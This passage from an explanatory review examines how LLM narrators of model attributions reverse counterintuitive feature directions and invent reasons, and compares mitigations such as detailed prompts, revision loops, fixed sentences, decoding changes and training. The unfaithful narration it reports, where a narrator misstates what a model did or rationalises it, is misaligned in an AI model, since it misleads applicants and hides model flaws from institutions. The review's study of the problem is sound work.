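An override sometimes leaves the reader with a more accurate belief about the world. Suppose a random forest has learned from a few unusual cases that students without family support are more likely to pass. A faithful letter would tell such a student's parents that their lack of help raised the prediction, and they might stay out of their child's schoolwork. A letter with the direction reversed would tell them that support matters, which is probably true. It would also be easier to believe, and Qu and colleagues cite several studies in which puzzling explanations made users trust a system less.

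But the letter is supposed to explain the school's decision, and the override describes a different model from the one the school used, which counted missing support in the student's favour. If the parents start helping and the school reruns the prediction, the student's predicted chance of passing may fall, and nothing in the letter will explain why.

The narrator also can't tell from the prompt whether a surprising pattern is spurious. A prior that corrects an accident of sampling will just as readily override a real pattern, such as the link between the word "fit" and bad reviews of car parts. Even when the override is right about the world, the school doesn't learn that its model has a problem and keeps using it to score other students.

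Flagging the pattern would protect the parents and still describe the model accurately. In the letter, the school could explain that the model rated the student's chances slightly higher because of the missing support. It could add that this reflects a pattern in past data and doesn't mean support does harm. The school could also send the case to someone who can investigate it.

This requires a way to recognise which directions will surprise people, and language models seem well suited to that. Qu and colleagues compared the expectations of BART, a small language model, with people's for 600 words from product reviews and found a correlation of 0.91. The prior that causes overrides could therefore help find the features that need a warning.

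Flags also create work for staff, who have to investigate them, and an applicant who learns from a letter that the model relied on an odd pattern may question the decision. If the pattern turns out to be spurious, the applicant is right to question it, and the school should reconsider the decision as well as the wording of the letter.

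## Methods that keep the narrative tied to the attribution

An institution can try to prevent overrides by changing the prompt, checking the finished text, adjusting the language model or changing the predictive model. Several of these methods have made narratives more faithful on average, and others have worked on related tasks. Few researchers have tested them on counterintuitive features alone.

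### More specific prompts

The easiest method is to give the narrator better instructions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared two prompts that contained the same data. The short one only briefly described the task, while the long one, which they used in their other experiments, also told the narrator to make each feature's sign and rank clear. Four models from 2024 explained 60 ordinary predictions with each prompt. Their sign accuracy was between 77% and 92% with the short prompt and between 96% and 99% with the long one. The long prompt reduced each model's sign errors by at least three quarters.

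Part of this gain may come from clearer wording, since the extractor has to guess a direction when the narrative is vague, but clearer wording also helps readers.

Even with the long prompt, however, the narrators changed back 15% to 31% of the signs in the inverted tables. The researchers did not try the short prompt on those tables, so the long prompt may have helped there too.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, used passages with altered facts to study conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. They tried presenting the passage as someone's statement ("Bob said..."), asking what was true "in Bob's opinion", and instructing the model to rely on the passage. They also added worked examples to the prompt. The table shows the share of GPT-3.5's answers that came from memory, out of those that came from either memory or the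 passage.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Plain question | Opinion wording and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| With true facts | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| With altered facts | 7.0% | 3.0% |

Examples with true facts made the problem worse, probably because a model can answer them correctly without reading the passage. Sample narratives in a prompt may have the same effect if they cover only typical cases, which are the natural ones to choose. Including at least one sample that correctly describes a counterintuitive feature would be safer.

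The opinion wording could also be adapted for narrators by asking "According to the table, did the lack of family support raise or lower the prediction?" instead of "How did the lack of family support affect this student?", which invites an answer from general knowledge. But the effect may be smaller for narrators than for factual questions. The same combination only halved GPT-3.5's memorised answers, from 22.5% to 11.6%, when the task was to identify how two people or organisations in a text were related. That task is closer to narration because a narrator's prior belief is also about a relation, in this case between a feature and an outcome.

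Prompts written for other purposes can do harm when reused for narration. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of conflicts between stored knowledge and context, includes a prompt that tells the model to answer from its own knowledge first and treat any context that contradicts it as probably wrong. This is a sensible protection against misleading documents, but it would effectively instruct a narrator to override the attribution table.

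*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends SHAP values and plots to GPT-4o with a "guard prompt". The prompt includes a reminder that a prediction is not a diagnosis and defines the symbols for the average and individual predictions, which ChatGPT had sometimes confused. Neither part addresses attributions with surprising directions. The evaluation asked users how understandable the explanations were, so it measured plausibility rather than sign accuracy. Each request took about 15 seconds and cost $0.017.

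### Checking and revising

Another approach is to find the errors in a finished narrative and have the narrator correct them. He and Martens built a loop that does this automatically:

1. The narrator writes a draft from the attribution table.
2. An *evaluator*, which combines an extractor with ordinary code, compares the draft with the table and reports, for example, that family support has a sign error.
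3. In some designs, a *critic* adds the correct entry and explains how to change the text. One version of the critic is a simple script, and the other has a language model condense the script's instructions.
4. The narrator gets the original prompt, its last draft and the feedback, and revises only what the feedback mentions.

In the main experiments the loop ended when the evaluator found no more errors, or after two revisions. Two of the five designs also included the coherence critic, which reads the text without the table. These designs always ran for both revisions. Every design started from the same 100 drafts by DeepSeek, and these are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all the roles:

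| Design | Narratives with errors | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 30 → 3 | 95.8% → 100% | 90.5% → 99.0% |
| Evaluator and critic | 30 → 9 | 96.0% → 99.3% | 90.5% → 96.0% |
| Evaluator and scripted critic | 30 → 8 | 95.8% → 99.8% | 90.5% → 96.0% |
| Evaluator, critic and coherence critic | 30 → 28 | 95.8% → 98.0% | 90.5% → 86.0% |
| Evaluator, scripted critic and coherence critic | 30 → 25 | 95.8% → 98.5% | 90.5% → 87.8% |

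Sonnet did best with the least help, because it only had to be told which entry was wrong and could look up the right one in the table. The critic's instructions also made Sonnet less likely to reword phrases that the evaluator then misread, so several of the errors left in the designs with a critic were false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed the critic more, as errors remained in 14 narratives without the critic and 5 with it.

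The loop also seems to work on counterintuitive features, although the evidence is thin. With DeepSeek, one narrative about a student still followed common sense after two revisions, both with and without the critic. In a longer run with the scripted critic and up to nine revisions, He and Martens attributed none of the remaining errors to common sense for any of the five models. This is plausible because "change the influence of family support to positive" is a much more direct instruction than a plus sign in a table. But counterintuitive features accounted for at most 15 of the faulty drafts, so a run on inverted tables would be a much harder test.

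The coherence critic mainly hurt rank accuracy. It also occasionally advised reversing a sign. Sign accuracy still improved with Sonnet, but with Llama 3.3 70B it fell slightly in one design, from 95.2% at the start to 94.0% at the end. A designer who wants a narrative that is both coherent and faithful to the attribution could edit for style first and check the signs last.

The evaluator both guides the revisions and supplies the final score, so if it misses a reversed sign, the loop stops and counts the narrative as correct. The evaluator also does not check the reasons the narrative gives. Suppose a draft says that the lack of support lowered the student's chances because help at home keeps students on track. Once the narrator changes "lowered" to "raised", the reason no longer fits, and the easiest fix is to invent a new one. The loop could therefore turn overrides into rationalisations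 and still report perfect sign accuracy.

He and Martens also replaced the single evaluator with a majority vote of five language models. With Sonnet and the simplest design, this left one narrative with errors instead of three, and with Mistral Medium 3.1 it left seven instead of 21. Some of the improvement came from removing false alarms rather than from correcting narratives. Overall accuracy fell in five of the 25 combinations of model and design. Three of these involved DeepSeek, which was better at extraction than the models that outvoted it. Sign accuracy fell in only two combinations, each time by about one sign in 400.

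Running all five designs on the 100 cases with Sonnet cost €10.70 without voting and €31.80 with it, or about two and six cents per narrative. DeepSeek cost well under a cent per narrative either way.

### Letting a script state the direction

The program that writes the attribution table into the prompt already has the sign of every attribution, so it could also write the sentences that state each feature's direction, such as "The lack of family support raised this student's predicted chance of passing." The narrator would write only the text around these sentences, and a few lines of code could confirm that it had left them unchanged. This would prevent the narrator's prior from overriding the attribution in those sentences.

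The surrounding text could still contradict the sentences the script wrote. A narrator might copy the sentence about family support and then advise the student to make up for this disadvantage. The evaluator from the previous method would still be useful for checking the rest of the text.

The main drawback is a loss of fluency. Several sentences of this kind in a row read like a form letter, and the result is closer to a description than to the connected narrative that Cedro and Martens want. An institution could reduce this problem by preparing a few wordings for each feature. For someone deciding whether to appeal against a refusal, a stiff sentence is surely better than one that reverses the direction of a feature's effect.

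In a milder version, the narrator still writes the prose, but words replace the signed numbers in its table. Instead of +0.07, the row for family support would read "raised the chance of passing", with the size of the effect in a separate column. The narrator would no longer have to work out what a plus or minus means for the outcome, a step that may have caused some of the errors in the audit of refusals, where every favourable feature had a minus sign. The change also brings the task closer to copying, which Sun and colleagues found to be barely affected by a model's beliefs. It would help less if the narrator reads the table correctly and then departs from it.

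Hiding the feature names targets the prior directly. The narrator would write about "feature A", and a script would insert the real names afterwards. Without a name or description, the narrator has no basis for favoring either direction. But the narrative also can't include anything useful about the applicant's situation, and its sentences may not fit once the names are restored, since "a high feature A" works for income but not for a missing savings account.

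Removing information can also have side effects. GPT-4o mini misstated more feature values when Van den Bulck and colleagues hid the protected attributes. GPT-4 fell back on alphabetical order when it had to rank unnamed features, though that task is much harder than reading the sign of an attribution.

None of the Antwerp studies tested fixed sentences, replacing signs with words, or hiding feature names. A useful comparison would give one narrator the same counterintuitive features in each format and count the reversals.

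### Changing how the model picks words

An institution that runs its own language model can also adjust the choice of each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*. The program computes the model's scores for the next word twice, once with the evidence in the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}(y) - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}(y)$$

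Here $z$ is the model's usual score for the word $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. When $\alpha$ is 0, the model writes as it normally would. For a choice between two words, the formula is easier to follow as odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{odds}_{\text{with}} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{with}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the earlier example of a narrator choosing between "raised" and "lowered", the odds of "raised" were 1 to 9 without the attribution and 4 to 9 with it.

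| $\alpha$ | Odds of "raised" | Probability of "raised" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 1 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

With $\alpha$ at 1, the narrator writes "raised". The method only strengthens whatever effect the evidence already has, so it would not help a narrator that misread the sign. For the second computation, the program should remove only the attributions, including the order of the rows. If it also removed the bank's refusal, for example, the method would amplify the refusal's influence too.

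Shi and colleagues tested the method on factual questions with altered passages, setting $\alpha$ to 1. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. When asked to end a proverb with an unusual word, it did so 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the method. FLAN-T5 11B, which was instruction-tuned, already followed the passage 73.0% of the time and improved only to 77.1%.

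Later results are less encouraging. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, as when a narrator has a correct table. Context-aware decoding made all four worse. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 89.5% to 25.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.3% to 70.5% for Mistral 7B.

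Much of the damage was to the text itself, because the formula exaggerates every difference between the two sets of scores, including small differences in how likely the model is to stop or continue. Qwen cut "Alexander Fleming" down to "Alexander", while Llama 3 8B copied long stretches of the passage when one word was enough. These models also had little to gain because they already followed the passage well. A narrator might avoid the damage by applying the adjustment only when choosing the verb for a feature's direction, but this is untested.

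Newer versions vary the strength of the correction. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed $\alpha$ corrects too much when memory and context agree, and too little when the conflict is subtle. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether a sentence involves a conflict before adjusting anything. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CoCoA also did worse than ordinary decoding when the passage was right.

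Their own method did better on the same questions, with 75% to 88% exactly correct, but it is a poor fit for narratives. At each word, it compares the model's highest probability with and without the context, and relies more on memory if the context has made the model less certain. This protects a correct memory from a false document. But in the example, the attribution makes the narrator less certain of "lowered", so the method would rely more on memory and nudge the narrator back towards the wrong word.

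All these methods need the model's word probabilities, which rules out services that return only text. They also need two computations for every word.

### Training a model to follow its prompt

Training can build the same preference into the model. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses pairs of answers to questions about altered passages. One answer is reasoned from the passage, and the other, which the paper calls "stubborn", follows the real facts. Training makes the first more likely than the second. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The training tasks are artificial and include passages that contradict common sense.

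*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) had a model generate its own training examples, which saves most of the manual labelling, and trained it to distinguish faithful answers from unfaithful ones. On two knowledge-conflict benchmarks, a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way recalled the information in its prompt 6.2% better than the best competing method. The gain is moderate, the model is small, and the benchmarks did not include attribution tables.

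Suitable training data for narrators would be easy to produce. A script could take a correct narrative, reverse the stated direction of one counterintuitive feature and use the two texts as a pair. Inverted tables would supply as many surprising directions as needed. The model could also learn to write convincing reasons for these directions, so the preferred narratives should leave out any reason that the data don't support.

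The training set should also include varied features, not just those with the most familiar associations, such as the one between past failures and failing an exam. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes that earlier work suggests well-practised rules should resist contrary evidence the most, but reports the opposite in its own setting.

### Preventing the predictive model from learning surprising directions

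An override requires a conflict between the prior and the attribution, so another option is to prevent the conflict by constraining the predictive model. A *monotonic constraint* allows the prediction to move in only one direction as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. For example, a school could require that more family support never lower the predicted chance of passing. Common software for models built from decision trees offers this option and, during training, rejects any split that would break the constraint.

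The constraint doesn't guarantee that the attributions will look sensible. The invented model with information about which students were struggling already satisfied the constraint, yet conditional averaging still gave the missing support a positive attribution. For a yes-or-no feature, the constraint rules out the surprising sign only if the attributions are computed with interventional averaging.

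The constraint can also make the predictions less accurate. The other invented model's only input was whether a student had support. Under the constraint, at best it could predict the average pass rate for everyone, so its AUC would fall from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This is an extreme case, and a model that also used past failures and absences would probably lose much less accuracy. The only way to measure the loss is to train the model with and without the constraint and compare the two on new data.

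A more serious objection is that the expected direction may be wrong. Someone who trusted the old labels in the German Credit data might require that a "critical" credit history never help an applicant. The model would then have to ignore the good record of customers who had in fact repaid their earlier loans. This would make the letters easier to write, but the model would wrongly refuse more applicants.

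Constraints are therefore best for cases that someone has already investigated, such as asthma in a model that decides on hospital admission. A constraint changes who gets a loan or a hospital bed, so it should improve those decisions. Making them easier to explain is not a good enough reason to add one.

### Admitting that a direction is surprising

If a surprising direction remains, the narrative can include it, with a plain statement that most people would expect the opposite and that the attribution does not show why.

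Narrators already flag counterintuitive features without being asked, using words such as "surprisingly" and "paradoxically". But they may then invent a cause, as with the student who had no absences. An institution could stop asking for reasons for counterintuitive features, or allow only reasons given in the prompt, such as the share of approved applicants with the same credit history.

Most of the necessary tools exist. The baseline narrator can identify the features that need a flag, and a script can then add a fixed warning to the sentence on direction. The extractor can help check for invented reasons, because it lists the reason the text gives for each feature, or "None" if there isn't one. If it lists a reason for a flagged feature, that would be a cue to compare the reason with the data in the prompt.

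Flagging a direction as surprising but correct might also make the narrator less likely to treat it as a mistake and override it, but no one has measured this. The narrator might also start calling ordinary effects surprising or speculating about flagged ones. Readers also differ in what they find surprising, and a loan officer may expect a pattern that puzzles an applicant.

### Choosing between the methods

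| Method | Overrides | Rationalisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | Far fewer sign errors on ordinary tables, but 15–31% of inverted signs still turned back | Encouraged if the prompt asks for reasons | Almost none |
| Checking and revising | Corrected nearly all signs, with few counterintuitive cases | Unchecked, and may increase | Up to about 2 cents per narrative, or 6 with voting |
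| Fixed sentences for direction | Impossible in those sentences | Still possible around them | Stiffer text |
| Hidden feature names | Should fall sharply, but untested | Little basis for inventing reasons | Loss of context and fluency |
| Context-aware decoding | Helped older models on factual questions and harmed newer ones | Unmeasured | Two computations per word, open models only |
| Training | Moderate gains on factual conflicts | Could increase if the examples contain invented reasons | Training data and an in-house model |
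| Monotonic constraints | Fewer conflicts to override | Fewer surprises to explain | Possible loss of accuracy and of real patterns |
| Flagging | Untested | Replaces a guess with an admission | Staff time to investigate |

The choice of narrator matters as much as any of these methods. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1.4% of the signs wrong in the audit, and GPT-4o mini got 28.8% wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend choosing narrators for their faithfulness. They found significant differences between social groups except when they used the two most expensive models and hid protected attributes.

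For a letter about a refused loan, fixed sentences look like the best starting point because they don't depend on the narrator's judgement. The script can flag the surprising ones, and a capable narrator can write the rest. A separate model should then check the text for contradictions and unsupported reasons. If the text still fails after two revisions, the bank can send the fixed sentences alone.
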